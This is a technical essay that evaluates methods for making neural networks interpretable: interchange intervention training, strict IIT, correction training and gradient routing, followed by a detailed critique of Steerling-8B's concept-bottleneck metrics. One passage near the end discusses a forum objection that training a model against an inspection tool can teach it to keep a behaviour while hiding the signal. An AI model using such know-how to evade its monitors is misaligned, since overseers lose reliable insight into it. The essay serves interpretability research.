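A concept loss rewards the black-wings unit for having the right value, but it doesn't reward the rest of the network for using that value. Designers can also train for that use by swapping the unit's value between inputs, as in the addition example, and penalising the network when its output differs from the one the algorithm predicts.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, called this method interchange intervention training (IIT). The designers begin with a causal model, which is the algorithm they want the network to follow, written as named variables and a rule for computing each one. For the addition network, the rules are S = a + b and output = S + c. Training then has five steps:

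1. Assign S to a hidden unit or a group of units.
2. Draw two training inputs, a base and a source.
3. Compute the counterfactual output from the causal model, which is 8 for the inputs in the earlier example.
4. Make the same swap in the network and record its output.
5. Adjust the weights to reduce the difference between the two outputs, then repeat with new inputs.

The gradient passes back through the later layers, then splits between the base run and the source run, where the swapped value came from. A single swap therefore trains the later layers to use the unit and the earlier layers to supply a usable value.

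IIT alone doesn't compare the unit's value with a label. A unit that held −S would pass every swap if the next layer subtracted it. If people will read the value, the designers still need a concept loss.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a tiny network for "and", which should answer "true" only when both inputs are 1. Its two hidden units are

h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂ and h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂

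and it answers "true" when h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1. This gives the right answer on all four inputs. The causal model assigns x₁ to h₁ and x₂ to h₂. If the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 0), copying h₁ from the source should produce "true", because x₁ now counts as 1 and x₂ already did. But the sum is 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, so the network answers "false". Six of the 32 possible swaps fail, which makes the IIA 81.25%. One training step raises the weights of 0.45 and 0.5 to about 0.50 and 0.55, with small changes to the output layer, and then all 32 swaps succeed.

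The two weights of 0.05 stay the same, though, so the unit h₁ still depends slightly on x₂ and leaks even with an IIA of 100%. IIA counts only whether each answer is right. The training loss, which compares scores, is still above zero.

### What zero loss would prove

Geiger and colleagues prove that zero loss on every pair of inputs guarantees an IIA of 100%. The total loss is a sum of nonnegative terms, so it is zero only if every term is zero. If a term is zero only when the network's output matches the predicted output, the network must give the predicted output after every swap.

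This would be much stronger evidence than zero concept loss. The causal model's prediction depends on the source only through S, so two sources with the same S must have the same effect on every base. The unit could still carry extra information, but the later layers could not use it in any of these runs. In the four-bird model, for example, the crow's 0.97 and the blackbird's 0.91 would have to be interchangeable. The proof also rules out a network that averages the unit with a second copy of S, which gives 7 instead of 8.

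In practice, nobody can check every pair. In one of Geiger and colleagues' tasks, each input combines four handwritten digits drawn from 60,000 images, which gives about 10³⁸ ordered pairs of inputs, so they trained and tested on random samples. A low loss on a sample suggests that most similar swaps would succeed, but rare failures can remain. *CAuSE* (2025), which applies IIT to written explanations of classifiers, describes IIT as guaranteeing that matching interventions have matching effects. That claim seems too strong for any network whose loss is only close to zero.

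The strength of the result also depends on how specific the causal model is. An IIA of 100% is impressive only if the causal model could easily have been wrong. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, fine-tuned GPT-2 Small to add three numbers and then searched its layers for the variables of several causal models. A causal model whose only variable was the complete sum had perfect IIA at every layer, because it did not specify the order of the additions. Causal models that add two of the numbers first were only partly accurate in the middle layers.

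*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) criticizes IIA on practical grounds because it requires researchers to propose a complete algorithm before they have studied the network. The same requirement limits IIT to tasks for which someone can write down the algorithm, so IIT suits addition better than bird identification.

### Results on three tasks

In the four-digit task, the top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. Digits 0 to 3 select the top right, 4 to 6 the bottom left, and 7 to 9 the bottom right. The training images never had a 1, 2 or 3 in the top right, and other digits were missing from the two bottom positions. The test measured whether the network could handle digits in positions where they had never appeared in training.

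Geiger and colleagues assigned the four digits to the four quadrants of an early layer in an image network. One comparison method, called multi-task training, is close to a plain concept loss. It trains a linear classifier to predict the correct digit from each quadrant and uses the gradient to update the network as well. Another, data augmentation, cuts and pastes quadrants of the input images and uses the causal model to compute the new answers. The table shows percentages.

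| Training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Training IIA | Test IIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.10 | 0.00 | 88.80 | 20.60 |
| Value matching (multi-task) | 99.64 | 0.00 | 89.35 | 20.50 |
| Data augmentation | 99.40 | 90.90 | 98.90 | 92.00 |
| IIT | 99.60 | 93.93 | 99.00 | 94.85 |
| IIT and value matching | 99.60 | 96.01 | 99.10 | 96.64 |
| IIT, swaps within one position only | 99.41 | 0.09 | 99.47 | 16.88 |

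Value matching barely improved IIA. The test put it at a disadvantage, because its classifier for the top-right quadrant was trained without any 2s in that quadrant, but value matching made little difference to IIA on the training images either.

In the full version of IIT, a swap could copy the network's values for a bottom-right 2 into the top-right position, so the later layers received digits they would otherwise never have received from there. Without those swaps (last row), training IIA was slightly higher, but IIT failed the test completely. The gain on new combinations therefore came from the choice of swaps. Since data augmentation produced most of the same gain by rearranging pixels, the four-digit task isn't strong evidence that designers need to intervene inside the network.

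A task with sentences gives better evidence. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Their causal model first computes how the two verb phrases are related. Data augmentation produced perfect answers but very low IIA, which means the network did not compute the answers in the intended way. IIT achieved nearly 100% on both accuracy and IIA, as long as the researchers assigned the verb-phrase relation to the sixth layer or later.

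IIT did much worse on the third task, which was to navigate a grid by following written commands. The table shows the percentage of action sequences that were exactly correct on four kinds of unfamiliar example, with IIA in brackets.

| Training | New colours | New sizes | New directions | New lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56.0 (44.3) | 41.7 (35.6) | 0.0 (0.0) | 5.7 (0.3) |
| Value matching | 76.9 (68.4) | 39.5 (45.8) | 0.0 (0.0) | 9.1 (0.2) |
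| IIT | 74.1 (70.6) | 65.7 (65.2) | 0.3 (5.2) | 10.2 (4.8) |
| IIT and value matching | 80.4 (70.7) | 74.8 (75.3) | 14.7 (11.8) | 25.8 (8.5) |

Here value matching raised IIA by 24 points on new colours, nearly as much as IIT did. A concept loss can evidently lead a network to use the labelled value, even though the loss doesn't require it to. Combining the two losses worked best throughout, but on new directions and lengths the causal model still described even the best network poorly.

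### Units outside the assigned set

IIT swaps only the assigned units, so other units can affect the output in ways that training never tests. Suppose the addition network also has two unassigned units, one holding a and the other holding −a, and adds both to S + c. Both units keep their base values when S is swapped, so they cancel, every swap gives the right answer, and the IIT loss is zero. But copying only the unit holding a from the source (4, 1, 0) into the base (1, 2, 3) changes the output from 6 to 9.

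Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, closed this gap with strict interchange intervention training. This method also swaps unassigned units, and adds a strictness loss that penalises any change from the correct output for the base. In the example the target would be 6, so training would remove the effect of the unit holding a. The causal model must then cover the whole computation. If no unit is assigned to c, for instance, the strictness loss will also penalise the network for carrying c to the output.

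Gupta and colleagues wanted networks with known internal structure to test tools meant to discover such structure. A program called Tracr can compile a short algorithm into a transformer, the type of network used for language models, but most of the resulting weights are zero. They therefore used compiled networks as causal models and trained more ordinary-looking transformers to match them. Their collection has 85 of these, for tasks such as checking whether each word has an odd number of letters, plus one for a simplified version of the "Mary" and "John" task. The assigned parts, called the circuit, are whole attention heads and multilayer perceptrons, which are the blocks that process each word separately.

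They trained their 16 main models until two scores reached 100% on validation data: ordinary IIA, and the share of swaps outside the circuit that left the output unchanged. For comparison, they trained the same networks with IIT alone. Those networks also had perfect IIA, but swapping components outside the circuit often changed their outputs. In the strictly trained models, such swaps usually changed no outputs and never changed more than 9% of them.

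On this collection, the discovery tool ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly outperformed another tool, subnetwork probing. Earlier comparisons on a few tasks had found no clear difference between the two. But the collection's models are very small, and each performs only one task. It's unclear whether strict training would work on a large language model, for which nobody can write down the whole algorithm.

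### Training a model to accept corrections

Concept bottleneck models can be trained for a looser kind of use that needs no algorithm. An early version randomly replaced p̂ with its true label in concept embedding models, and *Learning to Receive Help* (2023) introduced an intervention-aware form of the same model. For each training example, the procedure in *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) picks some concepts at random, corrects them, updates the estimated distribution of the concept values, and computes the output again. It repeats this with other random choices and minimises the average loss.

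In correction training, the target is always the right answer for the actual photograph. If the trainer writes "black wings = 1" into a run on a crow, the output should still be "crow", and a network that identifies crows through a side channel will produce that output without using the unit. Correction training therefore rewards use of the unit mainly on examples that the model would otherwise get wrong or be unsure about. Under IIT, the trainer would write in a swan's value and require a different output. Correction training is a weaker constraint, but it requires only concept labels.

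*TRACE* (2026), a model that assesses brain tumours from 3D scans, adds a penalty when its outputs with and without corrected concept values disagree. Its designers wanted to stop the label predictor from adapting to common concept mistakes, and they found that the penalty contributed more to performance than any other part of the training. The penalty can help or harm faithfulness. Correcting a wrong concept value should sometimes change the answer, but a model can avoid the penalty entirely by making its output independent of the concepts, so training relies on the ordinary task loss to prevent this.

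In *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024) trained networks without a bottleneck to respond to corrections. They used a small set of concept labels to edit the values inside a trained network, measured how much the edits helped, and fine-tuned the network to benefit more from them. On chest x-rays, the fine-tuned networks responded better to corrections than concept bottleneck models did. As with post-hoc models, this result is not evidence about how the original networks reached their answers.

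Later work shows that the benefit of this training depends on the model's design. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025) trained a newer embedding model with random corrections at probability 0.25. The corrections generally helped when the test inputs resembled the training data, but much less than in the original concept embedding models. The researchers attribute the smaller improvement to another part of the newer model's training, which already prepares it for corrections.

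On unfamiliar inputs, some concept models can't recover their accuracy even when someone corrects the concepts. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026) tested this by mixing inputs half and half with random noise. Corrections restored performance when the label predictor had the same mathematical form as the true rule from concepts to output. This is some evidence that specifying the rule, as IIT also does, makes interventions more reliable on new inputs, although the rule was known in all four datasets, which is rare in real tasks.

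### Choosing where a concept is learned

*Gradient Routing* (2024) instead uses labels to control where the network learns about something, rather than what value a unit should have. During training, each example's label selects a mask, which multiplies the gradients in different parts of the network by different numbers. If the mask for text about biology is 1 in one region and 0 elsewhere, that text can change only the weights in that region. The mask doesn't change the activations, and no loss requires any unit to match the label.

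The natural test is to ablate the region. If the routing has worked, this should remove what the network learned about biology and leave the rest intact. That would show that the region as a whole has a causal role, but it would not justify interpreting a high activation as "this passage is about biology", because nothing in the training ties the activations to that meaning.

Gradient routing, the original method, did not do especially well in a later test. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tried to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. Gradient routing balanced forgetting biology and retaining everything else about as well as a weak filter on the training text, but it used computation less efficiently. Its losses at the end of training were about the same as the weak-filter model's after a fifth of the training. The paper's own variant did better. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access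 Control* (2026) gives each type of data its own small modules throughout the network, and reports that removing a module eliminates the corresponding capability while preserving the others.

### Testing what training has targeted

After IIT, high IIA on the training pairs mainly shows that the optimisation worked, as high concept accuracy does after training with a concept loss. Training a network against a reading of its hidden values can make that reading less informative, but *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) found that the outcome depends on the training method.

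Held-out swaps of the same kind are still worth running, because a model can fail them. In the four-digit task, IIT without swaps between positions had an IIA of 99% on training data and 17% on test data. But held-out swaps can't reveal faults that swaps of that kind don't test for. Gupta and colleagues' IIT models passed them perfectly even though components outside the circuit affected the output, which takes a different kind of test to detect.

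Gupta and colleagues tested their 16 strictly trained models by changing components outside the circuit. Each row of the table describes one kind of change, which ideally would have no effect. The models were trained on only the first kind.

| Change outside the circuit | Result |
|---|---|
| Swap one component's value between inputs | At most 9% of outputs change, usually none |
| Replace one component with its average | At most 9% of outputs change, usually none |
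| Set one component to zero | Usually no change, but up to 43% of outputs in one model and 100% in another |
| Replace all of them with their averages | Accuracy of 63% to 100% on 14 classification tasks, and 0% and 53% on two numerical tasks |
| Set all of them to zero | Accuracy of 53% to 100% on the classification tasks, and 13% and 25% on the numerical ones |

The result for single averages supports the intended structure, since training never used that change. The failures are harder to interpret because both kinds of change can put a network in unfamiliar states, so Gupta and colleagues don't treat these failures as proof that the circuits are wrong. They also point out that an answer to a numerical task had to be within 0.05 of the correct value to count as correct. In the model that scored 0%, 84% of answers were within 0.25. But that model outputs a fraction between 0 and 1, so an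 error of 0.25 is large.

Some of the trouble may have come from testing one component at a time. When training later models, Gupta and colleagues swapped a random half of the outside components at once, to discourage components from acting as backups for one another. Training to a perfect score may also have affected other analysis methods. The gradients in these models were very small, which the researchers suggest could explain why two gradient-based discovery tools performed poorly.

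*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) more directly tests the difference between training a value and training its causal role. The researchers fine-tuned language models to report the activation of one of their own neurons at a given word. The researchers know the correct value exactly and can change it. After training on natural activations alone, the models' reports were accurate on new text. But when the researchers replaced the neuron's value, the reports mostly did not change to match, especially for neurons in late layers. The models had learned to infer the activation from other signals, much as a wing unit might rely on the beak.

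Tang and colleagues then added random replacements during training and penalised reports that differed from the replaced value. This fixed most of the problem, with the largest gains in the middle layers. It also made reports without replacements more accurate, particularly on text unlike the English training data, such as Bengali. Learning the right causal route apparently helped the models generalise.

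They accept a report as faithful only if it is accurate on both natural and replaced values. This is a sensible minimum, but a model could pass by inferring natural values from other signals and reading the neuron only when someone has edited it. Their own analysis suggests this concern is partly justified. The attention heads that carried natural values overlapped with those that carried replaced values but weren't the same, and some responded selectively to interventions. The better results on unfamiliar text make it unlikely that the model uses completely separate mechanisms for the two cases.

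The training also had to change the computation being reported. When Tang and colleagues switched off the fine-tuned weights while the model processed the original text, reports trained only on natural activations did not follow replaced values at all, even for early layers. Interventional training carried over to new word positions but not to neurons or layers left out of training, although the models could learn more of them with more data. Designers who want a unit to have a particular causal role will probably have to train that unit for it.

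## Evidence from language models trained on labelled concepts

A bird classifier can work with about a hundred concepts, but a language model that writes about any subject would need tens of thousands, and someone would have to label its training text with all of them. Earlier concept bottleneck language models covered narrower material. According to Madsen and colleagues, *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2025) used ChatGPT to define concepts for film reviews, Yelp reviews and news articles. The news concepts included world, sport, business and technology. Madsen and colleagues consider those labels high in quality but far too narrow for a general model.

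These models also build on the concept bottleneck generative model, which Ismail and colleagues introduced in 2024. It adds unlabelled units alongside the supervised ones, with a penalty that encourages the two groups to encode different things. Steerling-8B, which Guide Labs released in February 2026, applies this idea to a language model with 8 billion parameters and more than 33,000 labelled concepts. The test results discussed below come from Guide Labs itself.

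### Labels from other models

Steerling's pretraining text has about 11 billion passages, too many for people to label. The designers sampled 44 million and had Mistral-Small, another language model, tag each one with short phrases such as "missing pet". They grouped about 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 clusters by meaning. Mistral-Small rated each cluster's coherence, rejected about 17,000, and wrote a name and a one-sentence description for each of the rest. After the designers merged near-duplicates, 33,732 concepts remained.

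The designers trained a smaller network, the annotator, on 2.3 million of the tagged passages to label the full text. The concept loss therefore rewards a Steerling unit for matching the annotator's guess about a passage. Mistral rated these guesses on 597,000 other passages, from 1 (not present) to 5 (central to the passage). The average rating was 2.94, close to 3 (moderately present). The designers count a rating of 2 as a success, although it means a weak or tangential connection.

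The annotator also limits how many concepts it assigns to a passage, and the concept loss treats every unassigned concept as absent. If a passage discusses tax law but the annotator leaves that label out, training lowers the tax-law unit's activation. Some of these errors are probably systematic, like CLIP's errors on the artificial shapes.

Madsen and colleagues asked people whether the concepts' names make sense. For each concept, they listed the words that were most over-represented in the passages with that label. Nine people saw the lists for 100 concepts, without the names. They recognised a clear concept in 55% of their responses and found the list incoherent or noisy in 17%. Eight people then rated possible names for 34 concepts without knowing where each name came from. Mistral's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names that people had written in the first round.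 The names of similar but different concepts averaged 2.72 or 2.08, depending on how the researchers chose them.

This is good evidence that Mistral can name a group of passages at least as well as the study's participants could. But the study covered only 34 concepts, 0.1% of the total, and it compared names with labelled text. It didn't use any trained Steerling units, so it can't show what those units encode.

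### Splitting the hidden state

Steerling learns by filling in blanks. Training hides a random share of the tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network predicts what they were. At each position it computes a hidden state h, a list of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary language model multiplies h by a list of output weights for each token to get that token's logit, or score. Steerling first passes h through a concept module, which rebuilds it from three parts:

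h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

The known part, k̂, comes from the supervised units. Each concept i has a unit with a value kᵢ between 0 and 1 and a learned direction Kᵢ, which is another list of 4,096 numbers. The known part is the sum of kᵢKᵢ over the concepts with the highest values. The unknown part, û, works in the same way but uses 101,196 units without labels. The residual, ε, is whatever remains of h:

ε = h − k̂ − û

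In the final model, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts contribute at each position.

If W_y is the list of output weights for token y, its logit is

k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

and known concept i contributes exactly kᵢ(Kᵢ·W_y) to it. A user can therefore get a ranked list of concepts for any piece of generated text, with a number for each. Madsen and colleagues present this exactness as an advantage over explanations fitted to a finished model, which can only approximate what the model computes.

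### Why the attribution is exact

The attribution is exact because of how the designers defined the residual. Substituting that definition into the sum gives

h̄ = k̂ + û + (h − k̂ − û) = h

When all three parts are present, the output layer receives the original hidden state regardless of the supervised units' values. Madsen and colleagues state this identity in an appendix.

Suppose h gives the token "goal" a logit of 6. The table shows what happens if someone changes the supervised units and lets the module compute the residual as usual.

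| Supervised units | Known part | Unknown part | Residual | Logit for "goal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As trained | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| All set to 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Replaced with random values | −20 | 1 | 25 | 6 |

Every row decomposes the same output exactly. Someone could rank even the random units in the last row by their contributions, and the total would still be exact. Exact attribution is therefore no evidence that the network used the known concepts to produce its answer.

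Raising the supervised unit kᵢ increases the known part and reduces the residual by the same amount, so an interchange intervention that replaced kᵢ and recomputed everything after it would never change an output. To get the effect that the attribution predicts, an editor has to hold the residual at its old value. If Kᵢ·W_y is 4, raising kᵢ from 0.2 to 0.7 then adds 2 to the logit. This satisfies the agreement condition of causal faithfulness, but it would do so whatever the unit encoded, as with the weighted crow score.

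### What the training adds

Training can still give the supervised units a real role, because it applies random dropout to the residual, at a rate of 10% in pretraining and 30% in mid-training, a shorter second stage. When some of the residual is missing, the other two parts have to supply the information or the prediction gets worse.

The pretraining loss has four terms with equal weights:

total loss = language loss + concept loss + reconstruction loss + independence loss

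The language loss penalises wrong predictions of the hidden tokens. The concept loss has only one set of labels for a whole passage, so it first combines a unit's values k₁, k₂, … at the hidden tokens into

1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)…

The combined value is the probability that the concept appears at least once in the passage, if the values at each token are independent probabilities. A unit can therefore achieve a low loss by responding at any one token. In a passage about tax law, a value of 1 at a comma and 0 at "levy" and "deduction" would match the label perfectly. A hundred values of 0.01 would combine to 0.63. Attribution depends on the values at individual tokens, which can be wrong even when the labels for passages are accurate.

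The reconstruction loss trains the unknown part to match h − k*, where k* is the sum of the directions of all the concepts in the passage's labels. If the unknown part did this perfectly and the supervised units matched their labels, the known and unknown parts would add up to exactly h, even if the labels were arbitrary.

The independence loss guards against that by penalising correlation between the known and unknown parts. If the known part were random noise and the unknown part corrected for it, one would fall whenever the other rose, and the penalty would be high. A penalty of zero would rule out this kind of cancellation, at least for linear relationships.

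To limit leakage, the designers use teacher forcing. With a set probability, they replace the known part with k* before computing the output. In those steps, as in Koh and colleagues' independent training, the loss on the output can't shape the units' values. But users' text has no labels, so the model must also learn to use its own values. The probability starts at 1, falls to 0.5 during pretraining and reaches 0 by the end of mid-training, leaving the rest of training without this protection. None of the paper's four interpretability metrics measures leakage directly, and it is unclear how much leakage remains in the final units.

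The unknown part is replaced with h − k* on a similar schedule. When both parts are replaced, they add up to h again and the labels cancel out. Both replacement probabilities are 1 at the start of pretraining, so the labels probably have little influence on the output then.

Teacher forcing seems to help the directions acquire the right meaning. In a smaller model, final teacher-forcing probabilities of 0.5 and 0 gave about the same general performance, but a score for how well the directions match the concepts' names was about 3.7 with 0.5 and 2.6 with 0. This is probably because substituting k* adds the tax-law direction to the sum whenever the passage has that label, so the language loss can train the direction to reflect which words such passages contain.

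### How much the concepts contribute

Madsen and colleagues report four metrics after each stage of training. The last stage teaches the model to follow instructions.

| Metric | Better if | Pretraining | Mid-training | Instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept contribution (0 to 1) | Higher | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Concept loss | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Concept alignment (1 to 5) | Higher | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |
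| Independence loss | Lower | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |

Concept contribution is meant to show how much of a prediction goes through the concept module instead of the residual. For a token y, it is

(|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y|) / (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|)

averaged over many predictions. A score of 0.876 sounds like strong evidence that the output depends on the concepts, but the formula has two weaknesses.

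The score adds absolute values, so large terms count even when they cancel. Suppose the known part contributes +10, the unknown part −10 and the residual +1. The score is 20/21, or about 0.95, but the logit is 1 and would stay 1 if both concept parts were removed.

The contribution score also counts the unknown concepts. If the known part contributes 0.1, the unknown part 7 and the residual 1, the score is 7.1/8.1, or about 0.88. Steerling's score is therefore compatible with the labelled concepts contributing almost nothing. One of the designers' comparisons suggests that the unknown units have a large effect on the score. When they compressed the directions of these units in a smaller model, the score fell from about 0.90 to 0.80, while the alignment of the known concepts stayed the same.

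Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the model's release post, describes a more direct test, in which removing the residual had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This tests sufficiency, and it avoids both the identity and the problem with absolute values because the output layer no longer receives all of h. However, the unknown units remained in place, and the reconstruction loss had trained them to supply what the labelled concepts lack. The result is good evidence that the known and unknown parts together are nearly sufficient, but it could have been the same if the known part did very little.

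Training without a residual reduced performance more. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible of four endings to a passage, a smaller model trained that way scored about 0.31, compared with 0.36 for the same model with a residual. Guessing would score 0.25. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because they differ in model size and in when the designers removed the residual. Steerling has a residual because of the second result.

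### Whether the units detect their concepts

A concept loss of 0.002 also sounds excellent, but nearly every concept is absent from nearly every passage. The annotator assigned 4.93 million labels to its 597,000 held-out passages, or about 8.3 per passage. With 33,732 concepts, the average chance that a concept is present is about p = 0.000245. A unit that ignored the text and always output p would have an average loss of

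−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) ≈ 0.0023

The reported loss is rounded, so the true value lies between 0.0015 and 0.0025. A predictor that doesn't use the text would have a loss of about 0.0023, so Steerling's units could be about a third better than this baseline or slightly worse. The baseline is approximate because Steerling's validation passages may have more or fewer labels. With 10 positive labels out of 33,000, for example, it would be about 0.0028. A predictor based only on how common each concept is would do better than 0.0023, also without using the text. The concept loss therefore can't show that the units detect their concepts.

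Guide Labs reports a more promising figure in the release post, an AUC of 96.2% for detecting known concepts in held-out text. It doesn't specify whether it averaged separate scores for each concept or pooled all the concepts into one calculation. An average of 96.2% would be strong evidence of detection, because a unit that ignored the text would score 50%. A pooled score would be much weaker evidence, because always ranking common concepts above rare ones already gives a good score. For example, if 3% of the concepts accounted for 90% of the labels, a predictor that ranked those concepts above the rest, whatever the text, would have a pooled AUC of about 93.5%.

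Even a high AUC for each concept could come with many false detections. An AUC of 96.2% is compatible with a threshold that detects 90% of the concepts present and wrongly flags 10% of those absent. In a typical passage, that would mean about 7 correct detections and 3,400 wrong ones. A stricter threshold would reduce both numbers. The AUC also measures agreement with the annotator, so reproducing the annotator's mistakes raises the score.

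Concept alignment tests a unit's output. For each concept, Madsen and colleagues find the tokens whose logits its direction Kᵢ raises most, and Mistral rates how well those tokens represent the concept's name and description. A rating of 3 means some tokens are relevant but many are off topic, and 4 means the tokens mostly fit. The average of 3.77 suggests that a typical direction promotes broadly suitable tokens, with some irrelevant ones.

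This is probably the best of the four metrics as evidence about meaning, partly because no pretraining loss optimizes it directly. But it doesn't use the unit's value on any text, so a unit that activated on all the wrong passages could still score 5. It also relies on Mistral, the model that named the concepts, which may accept its own loose associations more readily than a person would. The human study reduces this concern for the names, but its participants never rated Steerling's tokens. Scoring the same tokens with shuffled names would make 3.77 easier to interpret.

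### Results at larger scale

Madsen and colleagues also trained many smaller models, with and without the concept module, to see how much the module reduces performance as computing power increases. They found a small, fixed effect on how performance scales, and no loss that grows with model size. Steerling averaged 51.6 on seven benchmarks, compared with 48.2 for LLaMA2 7B and 67.3 for OLMo 2 7B. All six comparison models used 2 to 16 times as much training compute as Steerling.

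The identity makes the small drop in performance less surprising. With the residual, the output layer receives the same hidden state as in an ordinary language model, so the module doesn't restrict it much. The smaller model without a residual is a better guide to the effect of a real restriction, and its performance clearly dropped.

All four metrics improved with compute in the smaller models. The researchers extrapolated these trends to Steerling, which used about 250 times as much compute as the largest models in the fit. Their prediction for concept loss was within 0.0004 of the measured value. This closeness means little, because 0.0004 is about a fifth of the loss and the baseline above is also close to the measured value.

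The paper's conclusion about the independence loss depends on which trend is fitted. A curve based on compute alone predicted 2.16 for Steerling, and the paper describes the measured value of 1.55 as better than expected. A second curve, which used model size and the amount of training text separately, predicted 0.62, which makes the measured value worse than expected. The second curve also fitted the smaller models more closely.

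The size of the independence loss is hard to interpret because, with the formula used, doubling the number of tokens in the sample roughly doubles the loss for the same model. If the sample stayed fixed between stages, the increase from 1.55 to 2.86 during instruction training means that the known and unknown parts became more correlated, which weakens the safeguard against cancellation in the version of the model that people would normally use.

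### Steering

Steerling amplifies a concept by scaling its direction Kᵢ to a standard length and adding a multiple of it to the hidden states in the later layers, before the concept module. The text may then change even if the concept's supervised unit doesn't respond. The output layer receives h, so anything added to h reaches the logits, and the residual carries whatever the known and unknown parts leave out. A natural test of the tax-law unit would instead set its value to 1 and check whether the model writes about tax law.

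Madsen and colleagues tested this on 72 randomly chosen concepts. Mistral gave each continuation two scores from 0 to 2, one for how strongly it expressed the concept and one for quality. The harmonic mean in the last column is low if either score is low.

| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Pretrained, concept described in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
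| Pretrained, steered | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Mid-trained, steered | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering clearly makes the named concept appear in text where it otherwise wouldn't. This supports the alignment result, because it shows that many directions push whole continuations, not only a list of likely tokens, towards their concepts. Overall, steering was no better for controlling the model than asking for the concept in the prompt, because it made the text less fluent.

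However, it is weak evidence about the supervised units. In the pretrained model, about a third of the concepts had units that stayed near zero at every steering strength. Madsen and colleagues explain that the model had never been trained with an added direction, so it had no way to respond to one. A unit that doesn't respond even to its own direction in the hidden state can't be what makes steering work.

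They addressed this in mid-training, using about 400 million tokens labelled individually rather than by passage. At tokens labelled with a concept, they added that concept's direction and trained with two further losses. One pushes the supervised unit's value toward 1, and the other pushes the model to give more probability to words that are over-represented in the concept's passages. After this training, steering at a standard strength activated the target concept in a single step. But the model had by then been trained to respond to steering, so the unit's response is weaker evidence.

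Two short mid-training runs, one with the steering losses and one without, isolate the effect of those losses. The run without them had a concept score of 1.208 and a quality score of 0.989. Adding them raised the concept score only to 1.244 but raised quality to 1.139. So most of the gain in concept score over the pretrained model came from ordinary further training, while the steering losses mainly helped the model write fluently when steered.

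Suppression has a similar limitation. The method subtracts the concept's direction from the hidden states and then lowers the logits of all the tokens that the direction favours. It leaves other tokens' logits unchanged because simple subtraction promoted unrelated tokens, such as "problem" and "breakpoints" for a concept about academic and commercial publishing. Lowering the favoured logits works whether or not the supervised unit was active. It would also make words about publishing less likely in a model that had never used the concept, much as a list of discouraged words would.

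### The objection that training creates an appearance

In a forum post also titled *Steerling-8B*, a sceptic objected that training the units to match labels could make the model look interpretable even if the concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. The sceptic called this an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", which means training a model on the output of a tool people use to inspect it.

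The comparison only partly fits. The technique is most dangerous when training penalises a reading, because a network can then learn to keep the behaviour without producing the reading. Steerling's concept loss doesn't penalise any topic, so it creates little pressure to hide one. The post also compares the concept module to a sparse autoencoder, but the module is trained together with the language model. Its supervised units are therefore more likely to have a real role than those of an autoencoder fitted to a frozen model. The causal part of the objection is much stronger, because the units' values cancel out of the complete sum.

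Madsen and colleagues argue the opposite, that designers should train networks for the explanations they want. They consider tools applied after training unreliable because nothing in the training prepared the network for them. They promise only a "targeted guarantee" for specified questions about an output and don't claim that people can understand the whole network. In the release post, Guide Labs also cited the contribution score, then over 84%, and argued that if predictions really flow through the concepts, editing them will change the model's behaviour "rather than nudging a side channel".

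The principle seems sound, and Tang and colleagues' experiment with models that report their own neurons supports it. But the contribution score doesn't establish the premise of Guide Labs' argument, because the unknown concepts are themselves a side channel that can bypass the labelled ones.

A test of necessity would address the objection more directly. Researchers could remove only the known part, keep the unknown part and residual at their original values, and check whether this worsens predictions more than removing equally large vectors in random directions. If the names are right, removing the tax-law unit's contribution should mainly worsen predictions of words about tax law, and only in passages where that unit was active.
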